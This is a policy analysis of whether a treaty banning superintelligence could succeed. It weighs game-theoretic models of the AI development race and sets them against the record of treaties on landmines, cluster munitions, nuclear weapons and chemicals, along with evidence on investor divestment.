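Much of this literature starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams differ in ability but share the same level of "enmity", which measures how much each minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

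When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With three teams of abilities 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by only 0.1, so it takes few precautions and the risk of disaster is 90%. Either of the top two teams can lower the risk by dropping out, because the other then has a larger lead and can slow down. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the leader drops out instead, the second team leads by 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%.

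Some developer always finishes the race in this model, so it can't represent a ban that works. It does suggest that a ban covering only one of the two developers could lead the other to take fewer risks. The formula has no term for states outside the race, so they matter only if they can reduce the enmity between the racers.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a less reassuring result. In its model, states choose between pausing and racing, and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one possible outcome, which the paper calls Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win at a safe pace and fears an accident. The laggard still races, since it can win only by taking risks and the frontrunner's pause improves its chances.

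The paper's formulas show how easily this can happen. One example assumes that the winner takes everything, technical uncertainty is moderate, and the frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both states played the same way. If both states think losing control would be exactly as bad as a safe victory would be good, the leader pauses and the follower races. An American halt could therefore encourage China to race, or the reverse if China took the lead.

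Each state moves only once in that model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two rivals watch each other and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the fastest possible AI development. Once the more capable system exceeds what safety research can handle, both rivals face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits.

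Fudenberg and Koh describe a "pacing" strategy in which the leader eventually pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. This looks exactly like Subversion until the follower catches up, when it has its own reason to slow down. So a Chinese company that kept working through an American pause would not necessarily be betraying anyone.

Whether pacing is stable depends on the danger. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and profits follow the parameters in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where a firm's own progress raises its profits with strength 2 and its rival's progress lowers them with strength 1. If effective danger on their scale is below 0.5, all-out racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each side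 expects of the other. Above 1.0, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In the example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit won't accept that loss if its rival never slows down. A modest outside penalty might change the decision near the danger level at which the two strategies are equally profitable, but it would achieve little far below that level.

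The model also suggests that non-developer states, such as Britain or Canada, could help without a ban or any other agreement by funding safety research. If the danger is constant once AI outruns safety, speeding up safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 of the maximum development speed lowers the two cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, which makes restraint stable at lower levels of danger.

The effect of monitoring is harder to judge because two models reach different conclusions. Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a cheat can build a larger lead before the other side notices. These findings can both be right, because teams in Armstrong's model cannot respond to each other over time and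 use information only to decide how much risk to take. Rivals who can punish a breach need to be able to see it. A treaty depends on that kind of response, so Fudenberg and Koh's finding applies better, at least among states that are trying to cooperate.

### How beliefs about danger change the result

People who say a ban is impossible usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when that description fits. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both face the added danger.

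Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared danger from accelerating reduces each country's payoff by less than 16, each accelerates whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is more than 16, neither wants to break a joint slowdown. A race would also be stable in that case, because a country whose rival is already accelerating faces the danger either way and has reason to accelerate too.

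*The Manhattan Trap* calls the second situation a trust dilemma and argues that superintelligence belongs there. It starts from the hawks' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, racing for it invites a great-power war and a loss of control, which a state trying to survive should want to avoid.

A race can turn into a trust problem even if states don't see losing control as extremely bad. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with moderate technical uncertainty, the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* imply that neither wants to break a mutual pause if losing control is at least about 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 2.2 times, each would pause even if the other raced. These thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9 when states are surer that superintelligence can be built. Anyone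 who takes extinction seriously would consider losing control bad enough to far exceed all four thresholds.

The outcome therefore depends on what leaders believe. The paper argues that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence of how an American president or Chinese general secretary would weigh the risk of extinction against the prospect of supremacy. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

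Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater fear will not stop the race. Because a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, it cancels out when a state compares deploying AGI now with letting its rival deploy first, but the prize does not. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the decision more harmful without changing it. Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious accident short of human extinction, which counts against the hope that a disaster would frighten governments into joining a treaty that is ready to sign.

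The argument is sound only if stopping does not make the state safer. In the example of two developers with independent 10% chances, stopping does make it safer, because one developer's withdrawal cuts the yearly chance from 19% to 10%. The danger therefore cannot cancel out. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will continue by default. Abraham and her colleagues start earlier, when both countries can still choose whether to race. They disagree about whether the race has already begun, and about whether a government believes its rival would deploy an equally dangerous system regardless. Root (2026), also writing for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is closer to Abraham and her colleagues, finding that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

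Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize with the loser. In the RAND model, a coalition could have an effect similar to prize-sharing by shutting the winner out of its markets. If that cut the value of being first from 100 to 60, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, and a smaller danger would be enough to make restraint stable. This works only for the commercial part of the prize, because a coalition of customers can't take away a military advantage.

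A state's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its beliefs about the technology. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack because it thinks its opponent is close to a decisive breakthrough, even if no breakthrough is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether both countries are racing, since so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap shows that a Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that China has a national project to do so. If Beijing is less committed than Washington assumes, a treaty might help by giving China an occasion to say so and accept inspections that could prove it, though signatures from other countries would prove nothing about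 China.

### What the models leave out

None of these racing models includes a third group of states trying to stop the race from outside. Readers have to infer what the models imply about a coalition from the factors it might change, such as the value of the prize, the speed of safety research or the ability to detect cheating. The models also don't use measured values. The 15% risk of catastrophe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely, and most of the other numbers were chosen to show how the mathematics behaves.

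The models also treat each country as a single rational decision-maker, whereas real governments face elections, corporate lobbying and disagreements among officials. Abraham and her colleagues further assume that both countries assess the danger identically, so their model can't represent a government that dismisses the risk facing one that fears it. Their model and the 2013 model both assume that somebody will build the technology. A third or fourth developer could also appear, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that more racers would leave less room for a pause.

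For a stigma-based treaty, the model's most important limitation is that every player's preferences are fixed. A state can learn, or change its mind about what its rival will do, but the model doesn't explain why it wants supremacy or allow it to want supremacy less. Norm theory holds that these preferences can change, as when a government comes to find its old practice shameful, and a model with fixed payoffs can't represent that change.

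The tipping formula can at least estimate how far norms would have to lower a holdout's valuation of the strategic prize. A holdout that values the prize at 1,000 stays out however many countries join. If years of argument persuaded its leaders that the prize was worth only 300, the tipping point would fall from 500 members to 150, which a large treaty with trade measures could reach. With stigma alone, at 0.1 per member, the value would have to fall below about 19 even if every other country had signed, and a government that valued the prize so little would hardly want superintelligence anyway.

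## What happened to earlier treaties that major powers stayed out of

In the formal models, a holdout's choice depends mostly on how much it values what a treaty would take away. Earlier treaties offer a rough check on this because they differ in how much the powers that stayed out valued what was banned, whether those powers had a substitute for it, how many states possessed it, and how much good the treaty did while its membership was incomplete.

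Landmines suit a stigma-based treaty on all four points. An army can instead hold ground with artillery, sensors, anti-vehicle mines or explosives that a soldier sets off by hand, all of which the Mine Ban Treaty permits. Around 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines, so no single holdout could undo the treaty. Each army that stopped laying them spared some civilians. If stigma could not keep a great power from laying mines, it would be unlikely to keep one from doing anything it needed to do more.

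### How the holdouts treated the mine ban

In *Authority in the Breach?*, Bower (2011) looked for the treaty's influence on non-parties in what they did and said. Lawyers similarly decide whether a custom has become binding law by asking whether states follow it and whether they do so because they feel obliged. For conduct, Bower relied mainly on Landmine Monitor, the annual survey of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had pressed for the treaty. For attitudes, he read officials' statements at treaty meetings and their responses to accusations that their armies had laid mines.

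The use of anti-personnel mines fell sharply. By American and campaign estimates, armies laid between 2.5 and 4 million of them a year from the 1970s through the 1990s. Landmine Monitor confirmed use by 17 states between 1997 and 1999, and only one of them, Senegal, had already ratified the treaty. By 2010 Myanmar was the only state known to still be laying them. War had not become rare enough to explain the decline, since researchers counted 32 armed conflicts involving a state in 2007.

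The United States fits Bower's argument best. In 1994 Bill Clinton became the first world leader to call for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. Bower found no confirmed American use after the 1991 Gulf War, even in the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although there were unproven allegations about Afghanistan. In 2004 George W. Bush's administration refused to join the treaty because the United States would lose "a needed military capability". But it also argued that the harm came from mines that stay live for decades, and that self-destructing "smart" mines were acceptable. Bower takes this as a concession, because the administration was accepting harm to civilians as the test and claiming that its mines passed.

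In 1999 China defended mines as a poor country's weapon, still important to states without advanced defences. In 2003 it told the treaty's members that it applauded their objective, and it has voted for the yearly UN resolution that urges states to join. Bower reports no Chinese use of mines, but China fought no war in those years that would have required them, so its restraint is little evidence that the norm influenced it.

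India said it was fully committed to eventually eliminating anti-personnel mines, but argued that until then, mines could be more humane than the force an army would otherwise use. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India laid long minefields along its border with Pakistan.

Russia fits this pattern least well. In 2002 it called a mine-free world "our common goal", yet it openly acknowledged laying mines in Chechnya, Dagestan and Tajikistan and along the Georgian border, presenting this as routine and offering no excuse. Bower found that Russia had apparently stopped laying mines by 2009, but it never renounced the practice.

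Russia, India, the United States and China all endorsed the aim of getting rid of mines in similar terms, so their statements are a poor guide to their conduct. Russia and India laid mines when they had a war or a border crisis, while the United States and China had less use for them.

Bower's design cannot separate the treaty's influence from this falling need. Mines help an army defend a fixed line. After 1991 the United States mostly fought from the air or in fast campaigns against weaker opponents, where a minefield can obstruct the army that laid it. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that some American commanders in the Gulf War, six years before the treaty, had been reluctant to use mines because they feared for their troops' safety and freedom of movement. A comparison with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty leaves legal, might have helped. If armies had given up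 anti-personnel mines but kept laying anti-vehicle mines, the ban would be the likelier cause.

Bower's reading of official statements also leaves little room for contrary evidence. When Georgia denied laying mines, he counted the denial as support for the norm. He counted Sri Lanka's plea of military necessity as support too, because Sri Lanka presented its use of mines as an exception. He even suggests that the uncertainty over Afghanistan exists because American officials wanted to hide what they did. Only open and unapologetic use, like Russia's, counts against his argument. He defends the method by analogy with torture, which governments practise and always deny. The analogy is fair up to a point, but mines still injure people when the government that laid them lies about it.

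The denials remain his best evidence. Before the campaign, armies treated mines like artillery shells, and nobody would have bothered to deny using them. Georgia had no treaty obligation, so its denial was presumably meant to protect its reputation. The treaty very likely made using mines embarrassing for governments that had never signed it, but it is much harder to say how many fewer mines were laid as a result.

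### When mines became useful again

Bower gave special weight to Finland, Lebanon and Poland. Each had a historically aggressive neighbour but was not using mines to defend its borders, which he took as a sign that stigma could outweigh military advantage. Finland and Poland both joined the treaty in 2012 and have since left it.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty on landmines because the threat from Russia had grown, as TRT World reported in *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". The three Baltic states left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). No state had left the treaty before, according to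 an AFP report on the latest Landmine Monitor, published by Boursorama as *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

Some of these governments first presented withdrawal as a precaution. Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to use anti-personnel mines, and Latvia said only that it could produce them. Poland and Finland have since begun preparing to return mines to their arsenals, according to Landmine Monitor. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that the Finnish purchase would endanger civilians and reverse decades of progress. In October 2026 Estonia's parliament lifted a ban on moving anti-personnel mines across the country, as Ukrinform's *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026) reported.

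Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty suspended for as long as the Russian invasion lasts. According to Global Rift, Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor has documented new Ukrainian production and use of mines, including 3D-printed mines dropped from drones. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a scale not seen anywhere for decades.

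American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with each administration. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member. American newspapers reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new policy without Biden's limit. The latest Landmine Monitor names the United States as a possible user of mines, alongside Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. If the United States has used them, it no longer fits Bower's argument, which it had fitted better than any other holdout.

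The obvious explanation for the five withdrawals is that mines had gained military value. The five states' view of Russia had changed, while the treaty and their knowledge of what mines do to people had not. As they left, they still promised to respect the law of war and protect civilians. The norm therefore survives in all five by Bower's test of statements, though it is failing in at least two by his test of conduct.

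About 162 states still belong to the treaty, and Boursorama notes that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, during a conflict. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. It hosted the treaty's negotiation in 1997 and has long been proud of the result, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than it embarrassed Poland. But Norway's border with Russia is also short and far from its cities, so it may have needed mines less.

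Casualty figures provide little evidence about whether the landmine treaty worked. Landmine Monitor recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. Some of the increase came from Syria, where families returned to land that armies had mined years earlier.

The case matters for AI because the great powers already see superintelligence the way Finland came to see mines, as protection against a dangerous rival. Five members left the mine treaty, even though all were democracies where groups could campaign freely and mines were much less tempting than superintelligence. It would be surprising if a similar treaty changed the behavior of states that had never joined.

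### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions are more useful to an army than mines, because one shell can cover a wide area, and the ban on them has had less influence on the holdouts. In 2008, the year of the treaty, the US Defense Department promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that almost always explode on impact. This promise came closest to the change that supporters of these bans hope for, but the department dropped the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements. In 2023 the Biden administration sent older cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. Neither Ukraine nor Russia had joined the treaty, and both have allegedly used cluster munitions since 2022. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

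No weapons are more valuable to the holdouts than nuclear weapons. *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) judges the nuclear ban by its supporters' own goals. Heather Williams studies nuclear policy at a Washington think tank, and her publisher, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, designs American nuclear weapons, so neither is neutral. She is still a fairly generous critic. She attended three of the humanitarian conferences that led to the treaty and credits them with educating a generation of experts, herself included.

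The supporters expected members to carry out their duties in the first few years, but only about half have submitted the required reports. Kazakhstan, a member, hosts a Russian test site where Russia tested a nuclear-capable missile in 2023. The Kazakh government said no nuclear device was involved. The supporters also expected the norm to spread to non-members. Williams finds that it has deepened somewhat among members but sees little sign of it elsewhere. China has expanded its nuclear arsenal, and Russia has threatened to use its nuclear weapons.

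The third goal is to get states to join. Sweden and Switzerland had backed the humanitarian campaign, but both declined to join the treaty. A Swedish government inquiry concluded in 2019 that treaty membership would block any future entry into NATO, which Sweden joined in 2024.

The treaty's growth has slowed as well. According to the ratification dates in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), 48 states ratified between 2018 and 2020, 17 in 2021 and 2022, and only six from 2023 to 2025. This is the opposite of a norm cascade, probably because most of the states with nothing to lose by joining had already joined.

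Williams traces the poor results to the theory behind the treaty. She doubts its three assumptions, which are that law drives disarmament, that states without nuclear weapons can influence states that have them, and that if some nuclear powers disarmed, others would follow. The last worries her most, because campaigners can press a government only where people are free to campaign. If they succeeded, democracies would disarm and leave Russia, China and North Korea armed. She notes that nearly 90% of the nuclear weapons that once existed are gone and credits the gradual approach of the states that owned them.

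Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped bring about the treaty, had answered several of these points in 2021, in passages that Williams quotes. He thinks the treaty gives the nuclear powers a legal basis for disarmament that they can use when they are ready. He says democracies argue more openly about human rights too, and nobody considers that a reason to drop the subject. He also says non-nuclear states have security interests of their own, since a nuclear war would kill their people as well.

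Supporters can also argue that it is too early to judge the treaty, because they expected outside states to start changing their policies within about a decade, and that decade has not yet passed. The Arms Control Association credits the treaty with a more modest benefit, closing a "legal gap" left by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which never expressly outlawed nuclear weapons.

Kmentt's best point is the one about security, which also applies to superintelligence, but it offers no way to get the holdouts to join. Williams's worry about democracies applies too. American campaigners can sue, vote, strike and leak, while Chinese campaigners mostly cannot, so a stigma that worked at all would probably work on the United States first, which many American officials would see as helping China win. The past reductions she describes point toward a bargain between the possessors, although New START,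 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Chemicals that harm the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol brought in China and India within five years, though both had refused to sign it in 1987. Their people used very little of the restricted chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but both governments expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator soon. They objected that rich countries had caused the damage and would now sell them expensive substitutes for the chemicals.

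Substitutes made CFCs easier to phase out, and no government thought CFCs were essential to its power. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It was developing alternatives, so it stood to gain from a rule that forced its customers to switch. The question for China and India became who would pay for new factories.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The protocol also provided for a ban on importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A Chinese factory that kept using CFCs would have lost access to most wealthy markets. This threat was serious from the beginning because the United States, Japan and the European Community were all members.

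The members also made joining cheaper for developing countries, which already had ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990 they created a fund to pay the added costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the tipping formula, the fund and the substitutes lowered the cost of membership, and the trade rules raised the cost of staying out.

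Partial membership also did some good by itself. Every tonne of CFCs that members avoided releasing left more of the ozone layer intact, although growing production in China and India could eventually have cancelled much of the gain.

China and India were poorer countries that wanted access to the members' markets and money. In AI, the holdouts are the main producers, and a coalition without them would consist largely of their customers. The coalition could offer to pay for safer alternatives, but $240 million would not interest companies that plan to spend tens of billions.

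### Chemical rules without Washington

The Stockholm Convention (2001) is a closer parallel. It restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in the bodies of animals and people. It first covered twelve, including the insecticide DDT and the industrial oils known as PCBs. More than 180 states have joined, including China, India and Russia. The United States signed it in 2001 but has never ratified it, because Congress has not passed the changes to domestic law that membership would require.

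American practice still matches the convention's original list fairly well, though the convention had little to do with this. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and halted the manufacture of PCBs in 1979, before the convention existed. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency persuaded eight major companies to phase out PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, by 2015. The convention's members did not list it until 2019. The United States often acted first, under pressure from its own regulators and courts, once substitutes were available.

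American rules differ from the Stockholm Convention where a product still has defenders in the United States. In 2025 the convention's members listed chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm children's developing brains, with some exceptions, but American farmers could still use it on several food crops. The convention also puts conditions on trade with non-parties in the chemicals it lists, and American exporters have to meet the rules of the countries they sell to. This gives the United States some reason to pay attention to the convention, but after more than twenty years it has not been enough to persuade the Senate to approve it.

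The convention works reasonably well without the United States because each country's cuts reduce the total amount of pollution. When China or Brazil stops using a pesticide, less of it reaches the Arctic, whatever American farmers do. A superintelligence ban would not have this advantage. The convention's members have also been able to add new chemicals without an American vote. They set a standard for most of the world's market, which is an achievement for a treaty that lacks a major power, and that standard is useful even if some countries don't follow it.

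### Where frontier AI falls

| Case | Value to the holdouts | Substitutes | Possessors | Good done by partial membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Low for most, higher for a threatened border | Several | Dozens of states | High: each army's restraint spares civilians |
| Cluster munitions | Moderate | Partial and costly | Dozens of states | High, for the same reason |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None for deterrence | Nine states | Low, since the members have none |
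| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, for growing economies | Good, at a price | A few big producers, many users | Moderate: less damage, at risk from new producers |
| Persistent pollutants | Low for most, moderate for a few products | Usually available | Many states | High: each cut reduces the total |
| Frontier AI | Very high, as the developer states see it | Partial for products, none for supremacy | Two states | Low: some delay, if the coalition can slow anyone down |

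AI is much closer to nuclear weapons than to mines in its value to states. The comparison is imperfect because the value of superintelligence is still a forecast, which includes some chance of catastrophe. No army has trained with it and no alliance depends on it, so in those ways it would be easier to give up than a nuclear arsenal. But companies have staked their future on the research that leads to it, and a government can hope for more from a weapon that doesn't exist yet than from one whose limits it knows.

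Supporters of a ban argue that specialised AI systems could provide some of the benefits expected from superintelligence, such as new medicines and better batteries, without being able to overpower anyone. If they are right, a developer state could keep much of the economic benefit under a ban, much as refrigerator makers kept their business after CFCs were phased out. A government that wants superintelligence in order to be ahead of its rival has no such substitute, because the value of supremacy lies in the rival not having it.

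Supporters of a superintelligence ban would have to persuade only two governments, the United States and China, rather than the nine with nuclear weapons or the dozens that had mines, but each of the two matters far more.

The comparison with mines and pollutants is least favorable to AI when some countries stay out of a treaty, because preventing superintelligence is close to a weakest-link problem, in which one holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. Partial participation would help more even with nuclear weapons, since if one nuclear power disarmed, there would be fewer warheads to launch by accident.

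### Which powers joined late, and why

Major powers have sometimes joined treaties they first refused. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is the most encouraging example for supporters of stigma. The United States signed it, but the Senate would not approve it, partly because the chemical industry and veterans' groups objected. Franklin Roosevelt still promised in 1943 that the country would not use gas first, and American forces kept that promise through the Second World War. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and asked the Senate again to approve the protocol. Approval took five more years because the government wanted to keep using tear gas and herbicides, as it was doing in Vietnam. The United States ratified the protocol in 1975.

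A non-party thus observed the core of a treaty for decades before joining it. Even Williams accepts that a norm against chemical and biological weapons exists, since states rarely use them and always deny it when they do. But Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all joined by 1930, so the treaty never depended on weak states alone. Many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and both sides in the Second World War had gas ready, so fear of retaliation may explain their restraint just as well as shame. The United States also kept its chemical stockpile after ratifying, which the protocol allowed because it bans only use.

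France and China refused for more than twenty years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China called it discriminatory because it allowed some states nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. France said it would behave as though it were a member. Both joined in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. China was also trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Reputation may well have mattered, but neither country had to give up its arsenal, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states all those that tested a bomb before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm to join, and they have not done so.

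| Treaty | Power that stayed out | Joined | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | United States | 1975 | It had already renounced biological weapons and the first use of gas, and had settled a dispute over tear gas and herbicides |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | France, China | 1992 | The Cold War had ended, both worried about new nuclear states, and both could keep their weapons |
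| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | South Africa | 1991 | It dismantled its bombs as the war in Angola wound down and apartheid ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | India, Pakistan, Israel | Never | Joining would require them to disarm |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | China, India | 1991, 1992 | Substitutes, a fund, extra time and limits on trade with non-parties |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | United States, Russia, China, India | Never | They want to keep the option of using mines |
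| Stockholm Convention (2001) | United States | Never (signed 2001) | Congress has not changed domestic law |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | United States, Russia, China | Never | They consider the weapons useful |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | All nine nuclear-armed states | Never | They rely on deterrence |

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons, given them up and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had secretly built six bombs. Its leaders wanted to end the country's isolation, which was partly due to stigma, though more over apartheid than over the bombs, which few outsiders knew about for certain. They also faced economic sanctions, and the Cuban troops they had feared were leaving Angola. South Africa was a regional power whose main threat had disappeared, and no rival was racing it to build more bombs.

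The United States and China would find it much easier to sign a treaty on the terms that France and China accepted when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 than to sign a full ban. Such a treaty would let the two leaders in AI continue and forbid everyone else to catch up. Both might join it quickly, but it would not restrict the race between them.

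## Financial evidence: whether a ban could steer investment

A treaty can affect companies in states that reject it, because those companies raise money and sell products abroad. Supporters of stigma-based treaties press banks and pension funds to stop financing companies that make banned weapons, hoping the companies will end production to win back investors.

### From a treaty clause to a company's decision

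The assistance clause in the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention finance, so each government has had to decide whether it covers loans or shareholdings. Stop Explosive Investments (2018), a campaign against financing the weapons, listed 35 states that had said it does.

Such a statement does not bind a private bank until a parliament turns it into law. Italy made financial assistance a crime in 2011 and adopted a separate divestment law in 2021, according to Stop Explosive Investments. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) counts 112 treaty members, but a fact sheet from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports that only 12 of them have laws against investing in the weapons.

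Banks and funds then draw up exclusion lists of companies they will not finance. If enough of them sell a producer's shares, the price falls, and the company has to give up a larger stake for every dollar it raises by issuing new shares. Lenders may also charge more. Either effect raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand, and makes some projects no longer worth doing. The company may also lose customers. Once these losses exceed what the banned product earns, the company has a financial reason to drop it.

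### Cluster munitions

Campaigners often cite Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, which announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded Textron more than seven years earlier, but the company had kept making the weapons. Textron told investors that it had become difficult to get approval from the White House and Congress for foreign sales. The Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia that May, after reports that the weapons were harming civilians in Yemen.

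Textron said it stopped making cluster munitions because it had lost customers. Stigma may well have contributed, since American officials were responding to the kind of harm that the treaty's supporters publicised, but it worked through the US government more than through the stock market. Leaving also cost Textron little, because cluster munitions were a small part of a business that also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters.

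PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, used to count the financial institutions that invested in cluster munition producers. It found 166 in 2017, with about $31 billion invested, and 88 in 2018, with about $9 billion. Much of the fall came from two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, dropping off the list of producers, so their shareholders could disappear from the count without selling any shares.

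The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha is a better example of pressure from investors and customers. It made cluster munitions, which had become an embarrassment in Europe, one of the markets for its solar panels. In 2020 it moved the munitions business into a separate company. Production continued under the new owner, and Human Rights Watch still lists South Korea among nine countries with evidence of recent production.

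A government that wants the weapons can also order them from a maker that does not need private investors. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). But Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States. The Israeli state owns the producer, Tomer, so pension funds had no shares in it to sell.

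### Nuclear weapons

For a few years the nuclear ban seemed to be driving investors away, but their number has since risen. The number of institutions with significant financial ties to nuclear weapons producers fell by a quarter between 2021, when the treaty entered into force, and the 2024 edition of the campaign's survey, according to Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*. The next survey, Muñoz and Snyder's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026), counted 301 institutions, up from 260. The Standard's *Investments in nuclear weapons production surge* describes this increase as a reversal of years of decline.

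Investors' holdings of the producers' shares and bonds rose throughout the years for which Muñoz and Snyder give comparable totals, from $461 billion in 2022 to $477 billion in 2023, $514 billion in 2024 and $709 billion in 2025. Fewer institutions were therefore holding more in total. Loans and underwriting, in which a bank helps a company sell new shares or bonds, dipped until 2024 and then rose to about $300 billion. The totals for holdings exaggerate how much investors added, because existing shares gain value when prices rise, and defence shares rose steeply in 2025. The survey also covers 25 companies, one more than before. But neither point suggests that producers were short of money.

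Muñoz and Snyder found 301 financiers in 23 countries, and only three, all South African, came from a state that had joined the treaty, so the treaty's members had almost no money in the industry to withdraw. The institutions that left before 2024 were probably also mostly from non-parties, which is modest evidence that the stigma spread beyond the treaty's members. But it is hard to credit the treaty alone, because Norway's wealth fund began excluding makers of nuclear weapons in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the treaty existed, and Norway has never joined it.

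Russia's war against Ukraine has since made arms finance respectable again in Europe. In March 2025 the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, widened the range of military projects it could finance, though it still excluded weapons and ammunition. In June the European Commission proposed to narrow an exclusion in its rules for climate-friendly share indexes from "controversial weapons" to weapons prohibited by treaties that most EU members have joined. Mines and cluster munitions would still be excluded, but nuclear weapons clearly would not be. In April 2026 Muñoz and Snyder described growing pressure on investors to back the defence industry. They reported that many investors had kept their policies on nuclear weapons, but some had announced changes over the preceding year.

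Under the Commission's wording, treaty membership has practical consequences. If most EU countries joined a superintelligence ban, a similar rule could exclude frontier developers from a whole class of European funds. But the loosening shows that exclusion weakens when governments decide they need the product, and the governments that would have to enforce an AI exclusion are also competing for data centres and AI investment.

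### How much exclusion raises the cost of capital

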